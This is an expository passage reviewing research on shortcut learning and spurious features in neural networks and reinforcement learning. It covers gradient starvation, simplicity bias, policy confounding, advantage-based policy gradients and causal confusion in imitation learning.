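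*Gradient Starvation* (2020) formally defined one feature as starving another if making the first stronger reduces the trained network's response to the second. The paper proved that this happens in a simplified model of a wide network with two coupled features of unequal strength. In a two-dimensional experiment, moving the points slightly so that a straight line could separate the classes made a network with 500 hidden units ignore one of two useful features. The network still ignored that feature with longer training, weight decay, dropout or a different optimiser.

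The same paper tested networks on photographs of celebrities in which hair colour correlated with gender. Blond men made up only 0.85% of the training data. A standard network classified hair colour correctly in 95% of all test images but in 40% of those of blond men, the worst group. Penalising large outputs, which keeps the gradients from fading, raised accuracy on this group to 83%, while overall accuracy fell to 92%.

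A second experiment, with coloured digits, is weaker evidence for starvation. The standard network scored 24% when the relation between colour and label reversed, and the penalised one scored 68%. But colour was the better predictor in training. It matched 80% or 90% of the labels, depending on the training environment, while shape could predict at most 75% because the experimenters had made a quarter of the labels wrong. The penalised network had learned colour too, since it scored only 9% when colour was the only information left. It did better with complete images because it had also learned shape.

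### Simplicity bias

Shortcut learning is solving a training task with an easy feature that is unreliable in other settings. One proposed explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn features that allow a simple rule, even when more complex features would predict the label equally well.

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines the simplicity of a decision boundary by the number of straight pieces it needs. One of the paper's synthetic datasets had 50 inputs, each of which predicted the label perfectly on its own. A single threshold on the first input separated the two classes, while each of the other inputs required four thresholds because the classes alternated in five bands.

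The experiments tested which inputs a trained network used by shuffling some of them across examples, which destroyed their relation to the label. Shuffling the simple input reduced the network's performance to chance, while shuffling all the complex inputs together had no effect. The result was the same with one simple input and 249 complex ones, even though the networks learned the complex inputs well once the simple one was removed.

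Another version of the test used images with a handwritten digit in one half and a vehicle in the other. One class always combined a 0 with a car, and the other a 1 with a truck. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy without using the vehicles at all, although a network trained on the vehicles alone reached 95%.

The preference can also reduce accuracy in the training environment. When Shah and colleagues added noise to the simple input so that it could predict only 95% of the labels, the networks still used only that input and scored about 95%, although the complex inputs would have allowed 100%. Wider networks, deeper networks and an extensive search over training settings did not improve the result. Ensembles and adversarial training, which trains a network on deliberately perturbed inputs, also left the complex features unused.

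These results come from datasets that Shah and colleagues designed to separate simple features from complex ones. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) defines simplicity bias without relying on such datasets. As Bombari and Mondelli describe the definition, a network shows the bias if its output hardly changes when its input is reduced to a small number of directions.

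Two papers suggest that the bias is strong but not inevitable. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) again used the images of digits and vehicles, and obtained networks that did use the vehicles. Its method identifies a network's most important features from how its weight matrices develop. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) found that networks classifying textures relied on a few coarse patterns, although the many fine ones predicted the label better. Without the coarse patterns, the networks learned the fine ones. In both cases the networks could learn the features they had neglected, so a lack of capacity can't explain the neglect.

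It is less clear what the networks prefer. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) found that early in training they rely on whatever varies most in the raw data, which in coloured digits is the colour. This matches the turbine calculation, where gradient descent first learned the direction with the largest variance. *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training dynamics, summarises evidence that networks learn class averages before more complicated statistics, and slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones. It also raises the possibility that networks learn common patterns first, and that common patterns in natural data happen to be simple.

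Whether simplicity bias favours the lagged copy depends on how the observation presents it. If the agent receives the position and its copy as two numbers on the same scale, neither is simpler. If a large, bright panel shows the old position while the cart is a few grey pixels on a cluttered track, the panel is easier to read and accounts for more of the variation in the image. Simplicity bias would then favour the panel, even though it predicts the return slightly less well. This is an extrapolation, since all of these experiments used classifiers trained on fixed labels.

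### Value targets that change during training

A bootstrapping critic has no fixed labels. Its target, r + γV(s'), is wrong until its estimate for the next state is right. In the corridor, if all estimates start at 0, the first targets for the four positions are 0, 0, 0 and 1. The least-squares fit to these targets gives the position a weight of −0.167 and the copy a weight of 0.667. The copy is more useful than before because the targets jump at the end, and a straight line fits that jump especially badly. Computing new targets from this fit and refitting changes the weights to 0.194 and 0.222. After many rounds, they settle at 0.118 and 0.235.

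The linear model soon recovers from its first targets because each round of fitting starts from scratch, whereas a neural network keeps the features it developed for earlier targets. Lyle argues that this makes early targets especially important, and that temporal-difference learning produces unhelpful ones.

The argument breaks the value function down into patterns across the states. Let P be the matrix of transition probabilities under the current policy, and let v be a pattern for which Pv = λv. If λ is close to 1, the pattern changes little, on average, from one step to the next. If λ is close to −1, its sign tends to flip at every step. When a table stores the values, Lyle shows that the error in each pattern shrinks in proportion to

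e^(−(1 − γλ)t)

With γ = 0.9, temporal-difference learning corrects an error pattern at a rate of 0.1 if it is constant across all states and 1.9 if it flips sign at every step. It therefore corrects jagged patterns up to 19 times as fast as smooth ones, whereas Monte Carlo learning corrects all of them at the same rate. Immediate rewards enter the temporal-difference targets at once, while information about the distant future travels back one step at a time. A network trained on these targets has to fit jagged ones first and receives the broad shape of the value function only later.

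To test the consequences, Lyle trained networks on a rapidly oscillating function and then on a value function. The networks fitted the training states but gave poor estimates for the states in between. Lyle also measured how much an update for one state changed the predictions for others in Atari games. In games with frequent rewards, updates to agents trained with the value-learning algorithm DQN affected many states together at first, but by the end of training they mostly affected one state at a time, as in a lookup table. This change did not occur when there was no reward to predict. In procedurally generated games, a critic with its own network behaved more like a lookup table early in training than the actor did, which is consistent with other evidence that critics memorise their training levels.

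These experiments measured memorisation and did not include a spurious variable, so they are only indirect evidence about the lagged copy. Training does little to make a network that treats each observation separately give the same value to two images of the cart at position 8 with different panel numbers. If the panel freezes, the agent encounters combinations of position and number that did not occur in training, and what it learned about position 8 may not carry over.

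More data of the same kind would not prevent this, because the early targets would still be jagged. Longer training makes later targets more accurate but does not necessarily undo the effect of the early ones on the network. Lyle's remedy is distillation, which trains a new network on the final outputs of the old one, so the new network is never trained on the early targets. In Atari games, the new networks changed their actions less when Lyle added noise to the image, and those trained to imitate the old agent's actions matched or nearly matched its score in three of four games. Distillation would probably not remove a dependence on the panel, because the old network's outputs would reflect that dependence and the panel would still follow the cart in the new network's training images.

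## How does the agent's own behaviour create misleading features?

A reinforcement learning agent usually collects its own training data. As its policy settles, it visits fewer kinds of situations. Variables that can vary independently in the environment then become correlated in the data, and a function approximator can use one in place of another.

The lagged copy on the cart's track depends on the policy in this way. Under "always move right", a 7 on the panel usually means that the cart is at position 8. If the controller chose its direction at random, the cart would be at position 6 or 8 with probability 0.4 each, and at 7 with probability 0.2. The panel works the same way in both cases, but always moving right makes it a much better guide to where the cart is.

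Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) named this effect policy confounding in *Bad Habits*. A confounder is a common cause that makes two variables correlate, and the policy acts as one because it influences both earlier and later observations. An agent that exploits the resulting correlations can fail at out-of-trajectory generalisation, which means acting well on paths that its policy normally avoids in the same environment. In their example, an office robot fetches coffee by way of a corridor and enters the printer room only when someone wants copies. One day an obstacle blocks the corridor, so the robot goes for coffee through the printer room and returns with copies.

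### A representation that is Markov only under one policy

Suau and colleagues describe the agent's state s as a set of observed variables, including past observations and actions if the task requires memory. A state representation Φ keeps only some of these variables. It is Markov if the variables it keeps are enough to predict the reward and their own next values for every state and action, which is the condition for a model-irrelevance abstraction. A Markov representation is minimal if removing any one of its variables would make it non-Markov.

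A π-Markov representation has to meet the same condition only in the states that the policy π visits, and only for the actions that π takes there:

R(s, a) = R^π(Φ(s), a)

Σ T(s' | s, a) = Pr^π(Φ(s') | Φ(s), a)

T is the environment's transition probability, and the sum runs over all visited next states with the same value of Φ. This can be a much weaker requirement. For example, if the policy keeps the agent at the starting point, a representation with no variables is π-Markov, because the agent receives the same reward at every step.

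The definition of confounding compares observing the variables in Φ with setting them from outside. A policy π confounds Φ if, for some state and action,

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a)

or

Pr^π(Φ(s') | Φ(s), a) ≠ Pr^π(Φ(s') | do(Φ(s)), a)

The left-hand sides describe what happens when the agent reaches these values by following its policy. The right-hand sides describe what happens when someone sets the kept variables to these values. The dropped variables can then take any value, including combinations the policy never produces, so the right-hand side may not be a single number. The definition is a test of whether the prediction that holds on the policy's usual paths also holds for every other state represented by the same Φ values.

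Suau and colleagues proved that if a π-Markov representation uses only some of the variables of a minimal Markov representation, then the policy confounds it. If the policy did not confound it, its predictions would hold in all states, including those the policy never visits. It would then be Markov with fewer variables than a minimal representation, which is impossible.

An agent may rely on one causal ancestor of the reward and ignore another because the first has come to reveal the second's value. It may also rely on a spurious variable. In another example by Suau and colleagues, an agent that always takes the same path through a grid world can choose its actions by a clock alone, much as with the timer in *Sonic the Hedgehog*.

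### Frozen T-Maze

In the Frozen T-Maze, the agent sees a green or purple signal only at the start and must walk to the goal of the same colour at the far end. The correct goal gives a reward of 1, the wrong goal −1, and each step −0.1. The agent always sees its location but must remember the signal. A minimal Markov representation consists of the initial signal and the current location.

Several routes to each goal are equally short. Suppose the agent learns to move up first after a green signal and down first after a purple one, and the two routes do not overlap. After the first step, its location reveals which signal it saw. Location alone is then a π-Markov representation, and the agent can forget the signal without losing any reward.

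Under this policy, an agent that arrives at the green goal always earns 1, but an agent placed there earns 1 or −1 depending on the signal. The two sides of the definition differ, so the policy confounds the location-only representation.

For the test, Suau and colleagues added ice in the middle of the maze, which makes the agent slide between the upper and lower routes. The agent's location then no longer matches the signal, so an agent that goes by location alone cannot tell which goal is correct. Because the ice changes the dynamics, this is not a shifted environment in the strict sense. However, the ice only moves the agent onto paths that were possible in the original maze, and an agent that remembered the signal could still reach the right goal.

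Suau and colleagues trained agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an on-policy actor-critic algorithm. Returns in the icy maze rose at first, then fell as the agents committed to particular routes. To test whether the agents still used the signal, the researchers switched its colour in the agent's record of past observations and measured how much the action probabilities changed. Before training, the switch had almost no effect. After 10,000 steps, it had a large effect in the upper right-hand cell. By 100,000 steps, that effect had disappeared, and the signal mattered only at the start of the maze. The agents had learned to use the remembered signal and then stopped using it, so unfamiliar locations alone do not explain their failure on the ice.

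### Key2Door and Diversion

In Key2Door, the agent must collect a key near one end of a corridor and open a door at the other end. It cannot see whether it has the key and must work this out from its past locations. Training episodes always start near the key, so a trained agent always has it by the time it approaches the door. Its current location therefore seems to be all it needs. In the test, the agent starts near the door without the key.

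The Diversion task shows that the problem does not depend on memory. The agent crosses a two-row grid and observes its column and row at each step. Since the best route stays in the top row, a trained agent can ignore the row number. In the test, a diversion sign forces the agent into the bottom row.

### Keeping the training data varied

A neural network can drop a variable during training, unlike a lookup table, which has a separate entry for every state. Suau and colleagues expected this to happen mainly once the policy has settled and the training data consist of nearly identical trajectories. They therefore compared PPO with DQN, an off-policy algorithm that learns from a replay buffer of past experiences, including some from older policies. Averaged over 10 random seeds, PPO's return in the test version eventually fell in all three environments, while DQN remained optimal in both versions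 long after its policy had converged.

DQN's advantage depended on the size of its buffer, which held 100,000 experiences. When the buffer held only the latest 10,000, DQN's test performance fell as well. These agents started with random actions and stopped exploring after 20,000 steps. The small buffer therefore lost its last exploratory experience by about step 30,000, whereas the large one discarded nothing until step 100,000. In a much longer run, the large buffer would presumably also fill with repetitions of a few trajectories.

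Continued exploration can make up for a small buffer. In the Frozen T-Maze, DQN with the small buffer coped with the ice if it kept choosing a random action 10% of the time. When Suau and colleagues replaced 20% of the PPO agent's actions with random ones, its test performance no longer declined. Random actions also helped in Diversion, but not in Key2Door.

Figures from a later study, *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025), suggest why. The study used a version of Key2Door with two actions in which the agent can see whether it has the key. If 20% of an otherwise optimal agent's actions are replaced at random, it still takes the best action 90% of the time, and it has the key in about 99.9% of its visits to the cell next to the door. Even an agent that moves entirely at random has the key in 83% of its visits. Because episodes start near the key, moderate noise hardly ever brings the agent to that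 cell without the key.

Noise can also make a task harder. Atari games are deterministic, and Suau and colleagues cite earlier evidence that agents can score well in them by memorising sequences of actions. A common countermeasure, "sticky actions", repeats the agent's previous action with a certain probability. Pan and Schölkopf (2026) point out in *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* that this makes the games less fully observable, because what happens next also depends on the previous action.

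### How the advantage function gives weight to rare experiences

Suau's 2025 paper is about the scores that policy-gradient algorithms give to actions. These algorithms change the policy's parameters in the direction

∇ log π(a | s) × score

averaged over a batch of experiences. The gradient points towards parameters that make action a more likely, and the score determines the size and sign of the step. The score can be the action value Q(s, a) or the advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which measures how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state.

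Suppose the agent's representation Φ contains only its location. The critic's estimate V(Φ(s)) is then an average over all states with that location, weighted by how often the policy visits them. If Q(s, a) comes from the returns that the agent collected, it still reflects the full state, including whether the agent has the key. For this case, Suau proved that

A_Φ(s, a) = (1 − P) · (Q(s, a) − Q̃)

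P is the probability of the state-action pair (s, a) given the representation Φ(s), and Q̃ is the weighted average action value of all other pairs with the same representation. By definition, V(Φ(s)) = P · Q(s, a) + (1 − P) · Q̃. Subtracting this from Q(s, a) gives Q(s, a) − V(Φ(s)) = (1 − P) · (Q(s, a) − Q̃).

For example, an agent might always move right in the cell next to the door and have the key on 98% of its visits there. Moving right has a value of 1 with the key and 0 without it.

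| Pair | Share of visits | Action value | Advantage | Share × action value | Share × advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key, move right | 0.98 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.0196 |
| No key, move right | 0.02 | 0 | −0.98 | 0 | −0.0196 |

If the scores are action values, visits with the key strongly reinforce moving right, while visits without it have no effect. A network that has started to ignore the key will then also move right more often without it. If the scores are advantages, the two kinds of visit have equal and opposite total weight, so they cancel out in a network that uses only location. In a network that can also use the key, they make moving right more likely with the key and less likely without it.

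Suau calculated the values for a less extreme policy that takes the best action 70% of the time. This agent has the key in 98.2% of its visits to the cell. Moving right has an advantage of 0.040 with the key and −0.960 without it. Without the key, the correct action is to go back for it, but this also has a negative advantage (−0.456) because every state without the key is worse than the average for that location. A single experience of going back therefore makes the correct action less likely. The agent can still learn to turn back, because moving right has an even lower advantage.

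In experiments with 10 random seeds, Suau trained agents on either action values or advantages, using PPO and a simpler policy-gradient algorithm, REINFORCE. In all three environments, the agents trained on advantages performed well in both the training and test versions, while those trained on action values performed poorly in the test versions. In the Frozen T-Maze, Suau also switched the remembered signal to see where agents relied on it. After 100,000 training steps, PPO agents trained on action values largely ignored the signal everywhere except at the start, while those trained on advantages used it throughout the maze.

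The agents trained on advantages also kept using several of the equally short routes, whereas the others settled on one route for each signal. When agents use more routes, their location is less predictive of the signal. The advantage function may therefore have helped by keeping the data varied as well as by giving more weight to rare experiences, but the experiment does not separate these two effects.

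The theorem concerns only the size of the scores, not what a network will learn from them. It also doesn't hold if a network estimates Q from the same reduced representation as V. Suau therefore argues only that advantages can reduce policy confounding, not that they guarantee a causal representation.

### Why the effect depends on finite samples

Replacing action values with advantages does not change the exact policy gradient. The probabilities of all actions in a state add up to 1, so their gradients add up to 0. Subtracting the same amount from the value of every action in that state therefore changes the updates from individual samples but not the average update.

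Suau's figures for the 70% policy can illustrate this. When the agent is next to the door and has the key, moving right is worth 1 and moving left 0.905. Suppose the policy has a single parameter here, the log-odds of moving right. Its gradient is 0.3 if the agent moves right and −0.7 if it moves left. Multiplying by the scores gives:

| Sampled action | Probability | Update with action value | Update with advantage |
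|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.7 | +0.300 | +0.012 |
| Left | 0.3 | −0.634 | +0.039 |
| Average | | +0.020 | +0.020 |

The averages agree, but if a batch happens to contain only moves to the right, the update with action values is 15 times as large as it should be. The agent then moves right more often, which makes another one-sided batch more likely.

Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, call this "committal behaviour". They studied bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among a few actions in a single state, and varied the baseline, the amount subtracted from the reward. Two baselines can give updates the same variance and still lead to different results, because a low baseline makes the agent more likely to repeat almost any action it tries. In one problem with two actions worth 1 and 0 and a baseline of −1, between 5% and 22% of runs ended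 with the worse action, depending on the step size.

*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) analysed the same algorithm, natural policy gradient, with the value function as the baseline, and proved that it then converges to the best policy. The baseline helps by making the updates less aggressive rather than by reducing their variance, which is unbounded with or without it. Neither paper included a misleading feature, but their results help explain how a policy can narrow its own training data too early.

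Larger batches bring the update closer to the exact gradient. If the agent lacks the key in 2% of its visits to a cell, then in more than half of all batches with 32 such visits, it has the key every time. With 256 visits, this happens in fewer than 1% of batches. In Suau's experiments, larger batches helped PPO agents trained on action values in Key2Door and Diversion but made little difference in the Frozen T-Maze. One likely reason is that these agents' routes through the maze became almost deterministic. Once a policy no longer produces some combinations of signal and location, even a very large batch will not contain them.

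### Why PPO failed although it uses advantages

PPO normally trains on advantages, yet it failed in all three environments in the 2023 study. Suau hypothesises that it failed because of a step found in most PPO programs, which normalise the advantages in each batch by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. In a direct comparison in Key2Door, PPO performed poorly in the test version with normalisation and well without it. This comparison is better evidence than the contrast between the two studies, which also differed in learning rate and some environment details.

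Suau's explanation of the result, that normalisation removes the scaling effect described by the theorem, is not quite right for a batch that contains both kinds of visit. In the example with 98% and 2%, the advantages have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.14, so normalisation turns 0.02 and −0.98 into 0.14 and −7. The rare pair's score is still 49 times the size of the common one's. *SeeUPO* (2026) makes the general point that batch normalisation applies the same two constants to every sample, so the policy that maximises the objective for that batch stays the same.

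But the constants differ between batches, which may explain the harm. Under the 70% policy, the standard deviation of the advantages next to the door is about 0.1 if the batch contains visits without the key in their usual proportion, and about 0.044 if the agent has the key in every visit. Normalisation therefore multiplies the scores by about 10 in the first case and 23 in the second, so batches that lack the crucial visits without the key gain influence relative to batches that contain them. This calculation uses Suau's figures, but Suau's experiments did not test the effect separately.

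Research on language models supports part of this account. In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) trained a model on 1,460 mathematical problems until it solved nearly all of them. The advantages should then shrink towards zero and the policy should stop changing, but normalisation kept the advantages large. Removing normalisation left the training reward about the same and improved results on separate test problems. The gain was modest on a larger set of about 40,300 problems. *Part I* (2025) found that dividing by the standard deviation amplifies updates too much when nearly all rewards are the same, as on an easy training set. These experiments show that normalisation can inflate small advantages in large models, but they did not test whether a model had dropped a variable it needed.

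### Evidence from larger environments

The direct evidence for policy confounding comes from small grid worlds that Suau and colleagues designed to produce it. They did not determine how often it occurs in realistic settings, and Suau drew no conclusions about whether advantages help in more complex settings. Tests in larger environments fit the theory but have not isolated the effect.

In one such test, from *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023) had agents controlling simulated robots take over in the middle of successful runs by other, separately trained agents. With a humanoid robot, PPO agents failed from 81.6% of the states that other PPO agents had reached, while those other agents failed from only 3.9%. For SAC, an off-policy algorithm, the figures were 38.0% and 0.9%, so off-policy training did not prevent the problem. With a four-legged robot, which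 is easier to keep upright, PPO's failure rate was only 3.5%.

Suau and colleagues interpret these failures as a simple form of policy confounding, in which agents may rely on superfluous features of their usual postures. But the states that different agents visited hardly overlapped, so a simpler explanation may be that an agent never learned to balance from another agent's posture. Lan and colleagues did not test whether the agents ignored a variable they needed.

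Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024), in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, did identify a specific misleading variable, but again in a small grid world. Their agent starts at one of the four ends of a cross and must reach the centre. Each starting point has its own background colour, so the colour perfectly predicts the correct move on the best trajectories. The colour does not predict it across all reachable states, because the agent can move between the ends of the cross while the colour stays the same. In 100 training runs, PPO agents learned the four training tasks perfectly but on average did not generalise to a new colour. Agents that first explored for a random number of steps in each episode, and learned only from what followed, did much better.

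The same method of varying starting states also improved performance in unseen versions of several larger tasks, including a first-person maze in the game engine ViZDoom and simulated robot control. But Weltevrede and colleagues measured only overall performance in these tasks, so the improvement could come from wider experience in general. They explain the additional states as a form of data augmentation and describe policy confounding as a complementary explanation.

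## Does learning by trial and error remove the problem?

Learning by trial and error prevents hidden common causes from distorting an agent's estimates of what its actions do. But the agent may still not learn which features of its observations affect return and which only predict it. An agent that learns from recordings of someone else's behaviour can be wrong about both the effects of its actions and which features affect return.

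### What an agent learns from its own actions

*Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (Schulte and Poupart, 2024) makes the strongest case for trial and error. In its example, a hockey player shoots only when healthy and close to the goal, and the shot goes in if the goalkeeper is injured. The player's health, the goalkeeper's health and the player's closeness to the goal are each decided by a coin flip.

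A coach who knows nothing about the player's health sees half of all close-range shots go in. But if the coach orders the player to shoot whenever the player is close to the goal, only a quarter of the shots will score, because half the time the player is injured and can't score. Health is a confounder that the player observes but the coach does not. When a healthy player is close to the goal, the chance of scoring is one half whether the player chooses to shoot or the coach orders it.

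An online agent is in the player's position. Its actions depend only on what it has observed, what it remembers and perhaps a random number that affects nothing else. Let h stand for everything the agent has observed and done so far. Schulte and Poupart prove that

P(r, o' | h, do(a)) = P(r, o' | h, a)

where r is the reward and o' the next observation. Putting these probabilities into the Bellman equation gives the same result for action values, Q(h, do(a)) = Q(h, a). The average return that followed an action is therefore a sound estimate of what the action brings about. The result also covers the agent's older data, provided that its earlier policies used the same observations, and recordings of other players in a game such as Go, where everyone sees the whole board.

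The result concerns do(a), but the problem of misleading features concerns do(η). On the cart's track, an agent can correctly learn what moving right achieves in situations where the panel normally shows 7. Even unlimited data of this kind may not show what would happen if a technician set the panel to 7.

The proof also requires the learner to take into account everything that influenced its actions, which a function approximator may fail to do. Suppose the hockey player's value network now ignores health, but its stored experience was collected while the player shot only when healthy. The network will then repeat the coach's mistake and value a close-range shot at one half. New experience corrects this, because the player starts shooting while injured and the average falls to a quarter. But this only works in situations the agent still encounters. Trained agents in Key2Door hardly ever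 reach the door without the key, so they get little new experience to correct them.

### What actions cannot separate

Suppose an agent observes two features, each equally likely to be 1 or −1. The first determines the return, apart from some noise, and the second matches the first in 95% of observations. If no action affects whether the features match, the agent can use only about 5% of its observations to tell them apart, whether it acts greedily, at random or out of curiosity.

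The correlation between the features is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, so gradient descent learns the sum of the two weights 19 times as fast as their difference, as in the turbine example. If the noise in the return has standard deviation σ, the standard error of the difference is σ/√50, or about 0.14σ. If the features disagreed half the time, the standard error would be 0.045σ. Varying the actions more does not reduce this error, though collecting more data does.

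With a lagged copy, actions do have some influence, because they change the latent state. A controller that always moves right sees position 7 with a 6 on the panel, or with a 7 after a slip. One that sometimes turns around also sees it with an 8, which gives it more evidence that the panel does not matter. Still, the cart moves at most one position per step, and one time in five it does not move at all, so its mean squared change of position is at most 0.8. Suppose the cart keeps running instead of stopping at the bay, and visits all eleven positions equally often. The variance of its position is then 10, and the correlation between position and panel is at least

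1 − 0.8 / (2 × 10) = 0.96

whatever the controller does. It can get a lower correlation by confining the cart to a small part of the track. If it shuttles between positions 4 and 5, the correlation is −0.6, but the agent learns nothing about the other nine positions.

Exploration also does not change the copying mechanism. The panel shows the previous position under every policy, so exploration cannot produce most of the combinations that would appear if the panel froze.

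Lyle, Zhang and colleagues (2021) showed in *Resolving Causal Confusion in Reinforcement Learning via Robust Exploration* that online agents can confuse correlation with causation when they explore too little. This happened even to algorithms with a PAC-MDP guarantee, which means that they act near-optimally in all but a limited number of steps. The guarantee applies only to the environment in which the agent learns, and the paper showed that an agent can meet it and still fail badly after a mild shift.

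### Learning from someone else's behaviour

In imitation learning, an agent learns from recordings of an expert. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, trains a model to predict the expert's action from the observation. The model never acts during training, so its training data doesn't include the results of its own mistakes.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate the danger with a car that has a brake light on its dashboard. A model that sees the dashboard can predict braking very well from the light, and so learns to brake when the light is on. On the road the light stays off, because nobody has braked yet. A model with the same architecture but no view of the dashboard has to watch for pedestrians, and drives better.

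Here the learner may see everything the driver saw, whereas the hockey coach lacks information. Schulte and Poupart argue that the model predicts the braking from the light it causes, which is possible if the recording assigns both to the same time step. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) instead treats the hazard on the road as a hidden variable that affects both the brake and the light.

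Something similar happened in a driving experiment in the game *Grand Theft Auto V*, whose results de Haan and colleagues reproduce. Models that also received the car's recent path predicted held-out driving data better than models without it (perplexity 0.834 compared with 0.989, where lower is better). But they averaged 6.5 collisions compared with 3.4, needed 2.9 interventions compared with 1.3, and covered about half the distance.

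The misleading feature is usually the expert's previous action, according to Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. If a recording has 100 frames at a traffic light that turns green once, a policy that repeats the last action is right in all but one frame, but it never drives off.

Wen and colleagues tested this on six simulated robots. The imitators saw only joint positions, so they needed two successive frames to work out speeds. Two frames also reveal roughly what the previous action was. The researchers measured copying by training a small network to predict each action from the nine before it. The imitators' actions were easier to predict than the experts' on all six robots. For Walker2d, a two-legged robot, the network's mean squared error was 0.0247 for the expert and 0.0046 for the imitator. One imitator fell over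 because it kept its right knee extended instead of bending it. Some agents controlling another robot, HalfCheetah, never started moving.

Wen and colleagues then trained the policy against an adversary, a second network trained to predict the previous action from the policy's internal representation. The adversary also receives the current action, so the policy has to discard only the information about the previous action that the current action does not also contain. The full method also limits how much information the representation can carry. They compared it with DAgger, in which the imitator acts and the expert supplies the actions it would have taken in the resulting situations.

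| Learner | Reward in Walker2d | Reward in Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| One frame | 363 | 275 |
| Two frames | 592 | 293 |
| Two frames, full method | 1,296 | 1,086 |
| DAgger, 100 queries | 701 | 978 |
| DAgger, 1,000 queries | 2,170 | 1,120 |
| Expert | 2,428 | 1,780 |

The second frame helped on five of the six robots, despite the copying. In Hopper, a one-legged robot, the policy with the adversary alone had about ten times the error of the plain two-frame policy when predicting the expert's actions on test data, yet it scored 683 instead of 293. Prediction error on an expert's recordings is thus a poor way to choose between imitators. DAgger's results in Walker2d support trial and error, since the imitator's own mistakes produce situations in which repeating the last action is wrong, but they also show that a few trials may not be enough.

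*Causal confounds in sequential decision making* (Swamy, 2022) describes cars that begin a turn and then drive in circles because the policy treats its own past actions as if an expert had chosen them. It reports a proof that, under certain conditions, training on its own behaviour is both necessary and sufficient for a policy with memory to imitate the expert successfully.

Noise that persists over time can mislead an imitator in another way. In Swamy's example, a pilot tries to fly a quadcopter straight in a steady wind. The recording shows the aircraft drifting left and then going further left, so an imitator learns to swerve left when it is already on the left. In flight, the real wind adds to the swerve. Swamy's solution uses earlier states, which the later wind cannot have influenced. The learner predicts the current state and action from the previous state, then fits the policy to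 these predictions, which removes the part of the correlation that comes from the wind. An online agent knows which command it gave, so it does not mistake the wind's effect for its own decision.

### Demonstrations from a player who sees more

*Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) shows the coach's problem arising in Atari games. In Pong, the demonstrator was a strong agent that saw the whole screen. The learner received the demonstrator's actions and rewards, but the left-hand side and top of its screen were masked, which hid the opponent and the score.

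The demonstrator tended to hit the ball towards the centre only when the opponent was stuck in a corner and could not return it. The learner could not observe the opponent, so shots to the centre looked better than they were. DQN trained on these recordings failed to find an effective policy, with or without memory.

A DQN that learned by playing the masked version of Pong itself also failed. Learning by trial and error removes the confounding, because no demonstrator's hidden knowledge distorts the data, but it doesn't restore the missing information. The DQN most likely failed because Pong is hard to play without seeing the opponent.

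Li and colleagues' method, Causal DQN, estimates a lower bound on the value of each action. With x as what the learner sees and r_min as the lowest possible reward, the bound is

Q_low(x, a) = P(a | x) · [r̄ + γ E max Q_low(x', a')] + (1 − P(a | x)) · [r_min + γ min max Q_low(x', a')]

P(a | x) is how often the demonstrator chose action a after x, and r̄ is the average reward when it did. The maximum is over next actions a', the expectation is over the next observations that followed a in the recordings, and the minimum is over all possible next observations x'. Where the demonstrator chose another action, the learner assumes that a would have had the worst possible outcome.

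In the hockey example, this gives the coach the right answer. The player shoots in half of all close-range situations and scores with half of those shots, and the attack is over after a shot, so the bound is ½ × ½ + ½ × 0 = ¼. The bound is exact here because injured players never score, which is the worst case it assumes, but it will usually be too pessimistic. In twelve Atari games, Causal DQN consistently outperformed standard DQN when the demonstrator saw more than the learner and the hidden information mattered. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (Juliani, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) has since extended the approach to continuous control tasks, using an upper bound on state values to shape the reward.

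### Choosing actions to test a hypothesis

If ordinary exploration rarely separates two features, an agent can look for situations that separate them. *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions* (Volodin, Wichers and Nixon, 2020) gives an example in which doing so matters even with unlimited data.

An agent can reach a reward through room C or room B. A single action takes it to room C. To reach room B, it has to choose the other action n + 1 times in a row, and any mistake sends it back to the start. Leaving either room earns 1. A linear model with no constant term predicts this reward from two features. Feature f₁ is 1 in both rooms, except that with probability p it is 0 instead. Feature f₂ is always 1 in room C and always 0 in room B. Both features are 0 everywhere else.

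Let q be the share of runs that end through room B. The expected squared error when the agent leaves a room is

q · [p + (1 − p)(1 − w₁)²] + (1 − q) · [(1 − p)(1 − w₁ − w₂)² + p(1 − w₂)²]

and the best weights are

w₁ = q / (p + q − pq)

w₂ = 1 − (1 − p)w₁

With n = 10, an agent that acts at random leaves through room B in only 1 of 1,025 runs. For p = 0.1, the table compares this agent with one that deliberately takes the long route half the time.

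| Policy | Weight on f₁ | Weight on f₂ | Error in room B | Error in room C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.010 | 0.991 | 0.983 | below 0.001 |
| Half of runs through B | 0.909 | 0.182 | 0.107 | 0.074 |

The first model looks almost perfect on its own data, with an average error of about 0.001, but predicts almost nothing in room B. Another million random runs would not change its weights, because they are already the best for that mixture of rooms.

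The example depends on the noise in f₁. With p = 0, w₁ equals 1 for any q above 0, so a single visit to room B is enough. More generally, Volodin and colleagues prove that random actions will eventually reveal the correct model if it is the only one that perfectly fits the data from every policy. This may take a very long time.

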